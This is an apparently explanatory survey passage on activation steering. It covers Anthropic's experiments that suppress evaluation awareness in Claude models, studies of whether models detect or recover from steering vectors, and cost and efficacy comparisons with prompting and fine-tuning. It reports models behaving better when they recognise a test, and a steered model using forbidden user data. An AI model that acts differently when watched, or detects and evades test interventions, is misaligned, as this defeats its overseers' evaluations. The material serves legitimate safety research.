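As the released Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in the blackmail scenario illustrates, a model's test results may not predict what it will do in deployment if it behaves better when it recognises a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low deception rates. In a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, Anthropic declined to publish full blackmail results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often written that it was being tested, and Anthropic expected it to be aware of this even when it didn't write so.

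One possible solution is to subtract a vector for evaluation awareness during the test. Anthropic has described such experiments in several system cards, the reports it publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests.

#### Claude Sonnet 4.5

For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic looked for SAE features that had become more active on honeypots during training, including one that represented "fake or suspicious content". Anthropic also derived representations from contrasts between prompts, such as one describing a scenario as real and another describing it as fictional. Suppressing these representations significantly reduced how often the model mentioned being tested, and misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*.

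In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was training a content filter and had access to user data marked "do not use". It left the data out without steering, but when researchers suppressed the "fake or suspicious content" feature, it used the data and acknowledged that this broke the rules. None of the steering experiments made Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more often than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1 did without steering.

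Anthropic gives two possible explanations for the pattern. An internal representation of being tested might cause the model both to mention the test and to behave better, or writing "this is a test" might itself improve the behaviour that follows. Neither explanation requires a deliberate plan to deceive the testers, since recognising a test might simply make the model's ethical principles more salient.

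Steering can show that a representation affects behaviour, but not how much it does so in an unedited model. Anthropic also measured the features in 1,000 unsteered responses to 100 honeypots, using an earlier snapshot of the model that mentioned testing less often. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance. They seem to explain only a small part of why the model behaved well on some attempts and badly on others.

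#### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models, with mixed results.

| Model | Stated awareness when steered | Misaligned behaviour when steered |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Fell significantly | Rose in some tests |
| Opus 4.5 | Fell | Little change |
| Opus 4.6 | Fell, most clearly in audits with one vector | Rose moderately in audits with that vector, stayed near zero in blackmail tests |
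| Opus 4.8 | Fell, but also with one control vector | Rose moderately on several measures |

Training may explain part of the difference between the first two models. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on prompts that resembled its honeypots and left those prompts out of Opus 4.5's training. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that change.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that researchers computed four contrast vectors. One contrasted a description of the assistant as "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" with a description of it as simply having a conversation. A second contrasted fictional scenarios with real ones, and the remaining two contrasted system prompts indicating a test with ones indicating ordinary use. The researchers subtracted each vector at every layer with a strength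 of 0.1, roughly the highest that kept strange outputs negligible.

As a control, the researchers also steered with vectors made from contrasts unrelated to testing, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". These are better controls than vectors of random numbers because they were made the same way as the vectors under test. If the train vector had changed behaviour as much as the testing vector, the researchers could not have attributed the testing vector's effect to evaluation awareness.

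Only the testing-versus-conversation vector had a clear effect in automated audits, where another model sets up scenarios and converses with the model under test. It reduced the model's stated awareness of being tested and moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful requests from users and with harmful system prompts. The steered model misbehaved more often than unsteered Opus 4.5 but less often than unsteered Sonnet 4.5. The other three vectors and the controls had much smaller effects.

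Results on other tests barely changed under any of the vectors. Rates of blackmail, research sabotage, framing someone for a crime, sycophancy and helping to deceive a user stayed near zero. Anthropic also tested for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly to hide an ability. Suppressing evaluation awareness or refusal didn't change accuracy on two sets of biology questions, so this test gave no sign of hidden ability.

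#### Awareness that the model doesn't state

The low blackmail rate would be more reassuring if steering had removed the model's awareness of the test. To check whether it had, Anthropic used an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Anthropic applied the oracle to 50 randomly chosen tokens from each blackmail transcript and counted the model as aware if any description mentioned being tested. Steering almost eliminated stated awareness, but the oracle still detected unstated awareness fairly often.

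This measure could overstate awareness, because a single false alarm is enough. If the oracle wrongly mentioned testing for 2% of tokens, and its errors were independent, it would label

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

of unaware transcripts as aware. The reduction caused by steering is therefore more informative than the level that remained. Still, there is no good evidence that the steered model treated the scenario as real, so its near-zero blackmail rate says little about what it would do in a situation it believed to be real.

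In the experiment on Claude Opus 4.8, one of the meaningless control vectors reduced the model's stated awareness of being tested about as much as the real vectors did. A drop in stated awareness can therefore come from disturbing the network in general, so it doesn't prove that a vector removed the model's representation of being tested.

Later models still recognize tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being evaluated, and that its internal representations seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use. So far, Anthropic has found that this recognition has only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

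### Which vector shows how the model will behave?

Each steering vector gives a different rate of misbehaviour, and no one knows which rate, if any, matches deployment. Anthropic acknowledges this uncertainty for Opus 4.6. The steered audits may show that the model would help with misuse more often in real conversations than in tests. But asking whether a request is a test could be part of how the model recognises misuse, and it might do the same in deployment. In that case, steering would remove a safeguard that the model would still have with real users.

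Suppose the log-odds that a model helps with a harmful request are −4 during a test, with recognising the test contributing −1 and recognising the harm contributing −2. In deployment, the model would still recognise the harm, but the contribution from recognising the test would disappear.

| What the vector suppresses | Log-odds | Gives harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| Only statements about being tested | −4 | 1.8% |
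| Half of the model's recognition of the test | −3.5 | 2.9% |
| All recognition of the test, as in deployment | −3 | 4.7% |
| Recognition of both the test and the harm | −1 | 26.9% |

All four vectors could make the model stop mentioning tests, so the absence of such mentions doesn't show which vector gives the deployment rate. The last vector would give the most alarming result and the first the most reassuring, but neither result would be correct. The second vector has the right direction but is too weak.

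A cautious developer might plan for the highest rate that any vector produces. That is sensible if the aim is to find weaknesses, but the vector may have left some awareness in place, and a better one might raise the rate further. The rate may also be too high, because the vector may have damaged something the model uses to recognise harm. If researchers try many vectors and report the one with the largest effect, chance will also tend to exaggerate the result.

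Researchers can check the method on a model whose deployment behaviour they already know. Hua and others did this in 2025 by training models to behave differently in tests and in deployment, then steering them to show the deployment behaviour on test prompts. This is evidence that steering can work as intended, but a difference that researchers trained deliberately may be easier to reverse than one that developed during ordinary training.

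For common behaviours such as sycophancy, a developer could compare steered test results with monitored real conversations and keep the vectors whose results best predict behaviour in those conversations. This won't work for rare and extreme behaviours, because there are too few real cases to compare. Anthropic concluded from the Sonnet 4.5 experiments that developers need more realistic tests and better tools for studying activations.

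### Can a model detect the vector?

Tests that use steering usually assume that the model can't detect it. If it can, steering to reduce the model's awareness of being tested could give it a new clue that it is being tested.

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open-weight models to detect added vectors. They computed CAA-style vectors for 500 concepts, such as London, and added one to the activation of the prompt's last token, about two-thirds of the way through the network. They used LoRA to train each model to report whether anything had been added and to name the concept. Some training examples contained no vector or a random one, and others had a prompt that suggested the wrong concept. They then tested the models on 121 new concepts.

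| Model | Detects steering, before training | Detects steering, after training | Names the concept, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

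None of the trained models reported steering in this test when no vector was present. In a separate test, researchers trained and tested Gemma with the vector at different token positions, and it gave false alarms 4% to 6% of the time. When they trained Gemma to detect vectors added a quarter of the way through the network, it reported steering every time, whether or not there was any.

#### Why detection is possible

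The theory behind the experiment treats steering as a signal and the normal variation between prompts as noise. The strength of the signal relative to the noise is

α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

where Σ describes how activations normally vary. Suppose the first number in an activation has a variance of 9, the second has a variance of 1, and they vary independently. The vectors (2,1) and (1,2) have the same length, but their signals are 1.2α and 2.0α. The second is easier to detect because it mostly changes a number that usually stays about the same. Increasing α makes either vector easier to detect, and Gemma's detection rate rose from near zero at strengths below 1 to above 90% at a strength of 2.

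The formula describes the best possible detector for a known direction, but the models learned a narrower one. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa computed vectors by other methods and scaled them to the same length, Gemma detected those that pointed in roughly the same direction as the CAA vectors.

| How they computed the vector | Cosine similarity with CAA | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression probe | 0.856 | 91% |
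| Ridge regression probe | 0.699 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.287 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.002 | 0% |

So training didn't produce a general ability to detect abnormal activations. In Gemma's later layers, the changes caused by different concepts gradually turned towards one shared direction, and the model's report depended on that direction.

#### What models can report without this training

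In October 2025, Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude models could identify vectors added to their activations without being trained to do so. Fonseca Rivera and Africa describe the reliability he reported as low. They also cite 2026 work by Pearson-Vogel and others, who repeated the experiment on open-weight models and found signs of detection in the middle layers that the final layers suppressed. A model's failure to report steering is therefore weak evidence that it did not detect the steering internally.

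These results don't invalidate Anthropic's tests of evaluation awareness. Models rarely report steering unless they are trained to, and the detection experiments add one concept at one token, whereas Anthropic subtracts a vector at every layer. But contrast vectors like Anthropic's are built similarly to the CAA vectors that trained models detect best. A developer who wants to keep testing with steering therefore has a reason not to train models to detect it, and could ask models about steering during the tests to check whether they can detect it anyway.

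#### Detection without resistance

A model that detects steering doesn't necessarily resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions. The versions trained to detect steering gave the intended wrong answer more often than the originals, by 4.3 percentage points for the smaller Qwen model and 25.4 for Gemma. Part of the increase came from the trained versions staying coherent. At the highest steering strength, 55% of the original larger Qwen model's answers were incoherent and so couldn't count as the intended wrong answer, while its trained version still wrote clearly.

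The training also made the larger Qwen model less safe. Without any steering, it complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1%. Gemma's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU and from 82.8% to 13.0% on school mathematics problems. Reducing the LoRA update by a tenth kept detection high, but accuracy recovered only to 58.0% on MMLU and 33.2% on the mathematics problems. At present, training a model to detect steering is a poor defence against someone who can edit its activations.

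### Models that recover while being steered

Conversely, some models recover from steering without reporting a vector. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them at every token with SAE features for unrelated topics. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate a probability while being steered with a feature for body positions. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. A judge model gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75, although the second still contained an irrelevant reference to optics.

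Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of steered responses and improved its answer in 3.8%. The other four models, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved their answers in fewer than 1%. None of the models restarted in any of the 7,892 responses without steering. The difference could come from size, architecture or training, and five models aren't enough to tell which. The count includes only explicit restarts, so it misses any answer that gradually returned to the subject.

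Off-topic text in the context is enough to trigger a restart, so a restart need not mean that the model detected the vector. In a control experiment, McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering, as if it had already written them. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the response. In the matched comparison, the steered model restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the response. Active steering therefore makes restarts both rarer and less successful.

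The improvement after the restart is harder to explain, because the vector is still being applied. McKenzie and colleagues compared three ways of continuing a response under steering. The continuation scored 8.7 for relevance with no earlier text and 30.4 after an on-topic passage written without steering, while the model's own text after a restart scored 54.5. On-topic context therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the particular wording of the correction or from an internal process that counteracts the vector.

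Some evidence suggests that processes inside the model contribute to these recoveries. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 SAE features whose activity differed between responses that matched their prompts and responses that didn't. Setting these features to zero reduced successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing random features didn't reduce them. The 26 features are a mixed group, and the researchers don't claim to have found a dedicated mechanism for monitoring errors.

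An instruction had a much larger effect. When the prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, successful recoveries rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on written examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but the restarts were no more likely to succeed. Steering the model during training might have taught it to recover more effectively, but that experiment didn't do so.

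A recovery rate of 3.8% is a small problem for developers who use steering to control a model, compared with anti-steerable inputs, but an ordinary instruction to stay on topic might make it bigger. Recovery could also protect a model against an attacker who edits its activations, since the process doesn't depend on whether a vector is harmful or helpful. In a steered test, however, a model may get a good result only because the steering wore off halfway through, which would falsely reassure the developer. McKenzie and colleagues didn't steer towards harmful content or against evaluation awareness, so it isn't known how often this happens in safety tests. Developers can check for recovery by measuring the steered behaviour at several points in each response instead of only scoring the final result.

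## Cost, access and combined use

Steering requires access to a model's activations. Anthropic has that access for Claude, but a developer who uses a closed model through an online service usually doesn't, since the service only accepts and returns text. Prompting may be that developer's only option. A provider can offer fine-tuning without releasing the weights, by training a private copy of the model on the customer's examples, and could offer steering in much the same way. With an open-weight model, every method is available, so the choice depends more on cost.

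### What each method requires

| Method | Access | Data | Work before use | Extra work per generated token | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Text | None, or a few examples | Write and test the prompt | Attention to the prompt | Delete the prompt |
| DiffMean steering | Activations | Usually tens to hundreds of contrasting texts | Run each text once, then search for a layer and strength | One vector addition | Stop adding the vector |
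| LoRA | Weights | Example responses | Train the added matrices | Two small matrix products, or none if merged | Detach the matrices |
| Full SFT | Weights | Example responses | Train all the weights | None | Restore the old weights |
| RLHF | Weights | Human comparisons | Train a reward model, then the language model | None | Restore the old weights |

Suppose a model has 32 layers and its activations hold 4,096 numbers each, which is typical for about 7 billion parameters. A steering vector for one layer is 4,096 numbers, or about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number. A rank-8 LoRA update to one square matrix, 4,096 numbers wide, consists of two thin matrices with a total of

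2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers

Updating one such matrix in every layer takes about 2.1 million numbers, or 4.2 megabytes. That is 512 times the size of the vector, but very little compared with the 14 gigabytes of a fully fine-tuned copy of the model. The difference in size between a vector and a LoRA update would matter only to a developer who stores a huge number of them.

### Is steering cheap?

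In *On representation steering*, Wu criticises papers that claim steering uses few computing resources without calculating how much a prompt would use. A prompt takes up memory because the serving software stores keys and values for each of its tokens at every layer. Attention averages the values, using weights that depend on the keys. A prompt also adds computation because each new token attends to all the prompt's tokens.

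Wu concludes that both overheads are negligible in long conversations, but his estimates are too low because he assumes 64 key numbers and 64 value numbers per token in each layer, the size of a single attention head. A conventional model of this width has 4,096 of each, so a 100-token prompt takes about 52 megabytes, far more than the vector or the LoRA update. Many newer models use less memory because their heads share keys and values. In a 4,096-token conversation, those 100 tokens account for 2.4% of the stored keys and values, regardless of how many numbers are stored per token.

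The estimates of computation have similar problems. For a 400-token prompt in a context of 16,384 tokens, the note's text gives an overhead of 0.001% and its table gives 0.06%. The overhead is about 1% if the calculation uses full-sized keys and values and includes the multilayer perceptrons, which the formula leaves out. A steering vector at one layer adds less than 0.001%. Steering therefore takes less computation, but Wu's main point still holds, because saving 1% is rarely a good reason to choose it. If every conversation starts with the same prompt, the software can also compute the prompt's keys and values once and reuse them.

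Computing a vector is also quick and needs little hardware. In the original CAA paper, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery (cited earlier as Rimsky), Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) computed one for a 7-billion-parameter model in less than five minutes on one graphics processor. Fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two processors.

Finding settings that work takes more computation than creating the steering vector. Panickssery and colleagues tested every layer with the vector added and subtracted, using 50 questions each time. For a 32-layer model, that is 3,200 answers per behaviour before any search for the best strength. Free-form answers take more computation because the model has to write each one in full. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, computed a vector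 for conciseness from 540 pairs of prompts, without generating any text. They then tested four layers and five strengths on 70 prompts, which required 1,400 responses of up to 512 tokens for each model.

Steering takes much longer than the few minutes spent computing a vector because of the search. Prompts and fine-tuning also need testing, so the search doesn't make steering more time-consuming than the alternatives. But Ostermann and colleagues note that developers still rely on custom code and manual tuning, so steering takes more engineering work.

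### Eight criteria for comparing methods

Ostermann and colleagues rate each method on eight criteria, based on a review of earlier research. A plus means studies commonly show that the method meets the criterion, a minus means they regularly report its failure to do so as a limitation, and a zero means the evidence is mixed, limited or dependent on the task.

| Criterion | Prompting | RLHF | LoRA | DiffMean steering |
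|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability: stable results on similar inputs | 0 | + | + | + |
| Generalisation: works in new settings | 0 | + | + | 0 |
| Specificity: leaves other behaviour alone | 0 | − | 0 | + |
| Compute efficiency | + | − | + | + |
| Data efficiency | + | − | 0 | + |
| Composability: combines with other changes | + | − | + | 0 |
| Usability: easy to apply and evaluate | + | − | − | 0 |
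| Reversibility | + | − | + | + |

Trained steering vectors get a plus for generalisation but a zero for compute and data efficiency. SAE steering gets a minus for both compute and data efficiency, because training an SAE takes a lot of computing power and many activations. Ostermann and colleagues call all the ratings "indicative rather than definitive".

Good evidence supports the ratings of DiffMean steering for efficiency and reversibility, as long as compute efficiency excludes the search for settings. Its rating of zero for generalisation also fits the finding that steering vectors still work on many changed prompts, but with less effect.

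Steering's plus for reliability is harder to defend. Ostermann and colleagues base it on tests with inputs similar to those used to compute the steering vector. But under those conditions, steering Llama 2 on 36 datasets moved about a third of inputs in the wrong direction, so a zero would be a better rating. The plus also ranks steering above prompting, which did better in most direct comparisons, although those comparisons measured average success more than stability.

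The plus for specificity has the same problem. It is based partly on the finding that CAA had little effect on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Panickssery and colleagues ran a version of that test with two options per question, where guessing gives the right answer a probability of 0.50. The unsteered 13-billion-parameter model gave it 0.63. Subtracting the hallucination vector reduced this to 0.57, removing nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. Most other vectors did less damage, but knowledge tests also don't detect changes in behaviour, such as the weaker refusals caused by a vector for JSON formatting.

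Whether RLHF deserves the table's minus for reversibility depends on what reversing means. A developer can undo RLHF by restoring a saved copy of the weights, although Ostermann and colleagues write that it requires retraining from the base model. But RLHF is much less flexible than steering, because a developer can't adjust its strength from one request to the next. The table also treats RLHF and LoRA as alternatives, but they can be combined, because RLHF is a training objective and LoRA is a choice of which parameters to train. A developer who uses RLHF to train LoRA matrices can detach them afterwards.

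LoRA's plus rating for composability is also doubtful. The appendix cites studies that combined separately trained LoRA updates, but according to the main text, combining them cleanly is still challenging. A zero, the same rating as steering, would be more consistent.

### Steering on top of prompts and fine-tuning

Panickssery and colleagues were among the first to test whether steering adds anything to the established methods. They gave Llama 2 13B Chat a system prompt asking for a behaviour, then added the CAA vector for the same behaviour. The table shows the average probability the model assigned to the answer that matched the behaviour on 50 multiple-choice questions.

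| Behaviour | Neither | Prompt | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Accepting correction | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

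Combining a prompt with a steering vector worked best for increasing five behaviours. For sycophancy and refusal, adding the vector made the prompt slightly less effective. The combination was less useful for reducing behaviours. A discouraging prompt plus a subtracted vector clearly improved on the better of the two methods alone only for refusal and accepting correction.

Adding steering to fine-tuned models gave more mixed results. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model towards each behaviour, then had GPT-4 score its free-form answers on a ten-point scale. Adding the vector raised the score for three of the seven behaviours, with the largest gain, from 3.50 to 6.16, for preferring immediate rewards. Adding the vector for refusal lowered the score from 5.34 to 4.42. Fine-tuning on sycophantic multiple-choice answers didn't make the free-form answers more sycophantic,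 and their score fell from 0.58 to zero. The researchers hadn't tuned the training settings, so better fine-tuning might have left less for steering to add.

Later work also supports combining methods, at least on some tasks. Painless Activation Steering improved models that had already gone through SFT on TruthfulQA, but training weights and activation edits together made little difference on other tests.

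### Control and quality in summaries

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) tested whether steering damages longer texts, which multiple-choice questions can't show. They steered 13 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, as the models summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They steered the summaries towards a topic, a sentiment, toxicity or simpler language. The vectors were differences of means, computed from 100 contrasting pairs for most properties.

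Steering controlled everything except toxicity, which appeared only at strengths that ruined the text. GPT-5-mini scored 250 summaries at each strength from 0 to 1 as a check on the automatic measurements. The table shows some of the results for steering towards simpler language.

| Steering strength | Simplicity | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
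| −0.5 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

A strength of 0.5 made the summaries as simple as they would get. Going further only made them less fluent and less accurate.

Braun and colleagues found that steering damages text in two stages. The model first invents details that suit the steering target, then at higher strengths repeats words associated with that target. The invented details are harder to notice because the text still reads well. For example, one article was about criticism of the airline Finnair over its flights through Ukrainian airspace. The unsteered summary reported the criticism, but with positive steering at a strength of 1.5, the same small Llama model wrote that Finnair had been praised for reassuring passengers. Larger models were more resistant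 to both kinds of damage.

Prompting hardly affected quality, but it gave weaker control than steering in the smallest models. With Llama 1B, a prompt asking for an optimistic summary moved average sentiment from −0.08 to 0.27, on a scale from −1 to 1. Steering moved it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and to 0.79 at a strength of 2, but quality can suffer badly at the higher strength. In larger models, the two methods gave about the same control. The prompts only added a short phrase to the request for a summary, and more careful ones might have done better.

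Combining prompting with steering gave the strongest control. In Gemma 12B, a prompt plus steering at a strength of 0.5 shifted average sentiment by about 0.5 in either direction, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 for the same shift. At the same strength, the combination could damage quality more than steering alone, so its advantage comes from allowing a weaker edit. But the prompt changed from neutral to encouraging when the strength rose from 0 to 0.5, so part of the shift must be due to the prompt. A developer should compare the combination with the prompt alone before deciding to add a vector.

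Combining prompting with steering also made toxic summaries possible at moderate strengths in Llama 3B, where neither method had much effect alone. Testing a model's safety training against each method separately could therefore miss a weakness.

### Several vectors at once

A developer may want to change more than one behaviour, for example to make replies both less sycophantic and more concise. The simplest approach is to add the vectors together, but they can interfere with each other. Suppose two vectors have length one and a cosine similarity of c. If the software adds both at a strength of α, the activation moves along each of them by

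α(1 + c)

*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarity of −0.45 between the vectors for concise and expert tones in Llama-3.2-3B. If both were added, each would have only 55% of its usual effect along its own direction. The vectors for casual and empathetic tones had a similarity of 0.46, so each would have 146% of its usual effect. Vectors for personality traits in the same model also differed in length, by up to 2.8 times at one layer, and without rescaling the longest would dominate.

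Combining steering vectors limits how strongly each can be applied, even when they are at right angles to each other. Three such vectors of length one add up to an edit of length √3, or about 1.73. If the text starts to break down at a length of one, the software has to reduce each vector to about 58% of its strength.

Ghasemi and colleagues tested five traits (deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy) singly and in every possible pair and trio. In each case, they searched for the greatest steering strength that kept the text coherent. The table shows the average rise in trait scores over no steering, on a scale from 0 to 10, for CAA vector addition and for their own method, ORBIT, which rotates activations towards a combination of the traits' directions.

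| Model | Method | One trait | Two traits | Three traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | CAA | 1.26 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | ORBIT | 2.56 | 2.27 | 1.83 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | CAA | 1.60 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | ORBIT | 2.19 | 1.78 | 1.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CAA | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ORBIT | 1.51 | 1.67 | 1.97 |

In Qwen, adding a second CAA vector removed almost the entire effect. ORBIT kept much more of it, but the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of rotation, because ORBIT also edits every layer and skips tokens that already match the target. ORBIT also did better with a single trait, and that advantage can't come from avoiding interference between traits.

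Kang and colleagues think the choice of layers and strengths explains many earlier failures. They added vectors for language and conciseness at separate layers, each at the settings that had worked best alone. They report that both behaviours changed as intended. The two vectors were nearly at right angles, and combinations of more similar vectors were less reliable. One example they count as a success is less convincing. Asked how vaccines and herd immunity work, Llama-3.1-8B produced a single line of ungrammatical German that didn't mention herd immunity. Such an answer can still score well for conciseness because their score measures only length.

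Another remedy is to remove the overlap between vectors before adding them. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that this reduces interference but doesn't eliminate it. Warmth and sycophancy were hard to separate, probably because some examples written to show one trait also showed the other. Removing the overlap can't fully correct for such examples, so a developer who wants a warm assistant that doesn't flatter people may need examples that show warmth without flattery.

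Combining traits also means more searches for settings. Ghasemi and colleagues needed 25 searches per model to cover their five traits alone, in pairs and in trios. Covering all 13 traits in their full benchmark the same way would take 377 searches per model.
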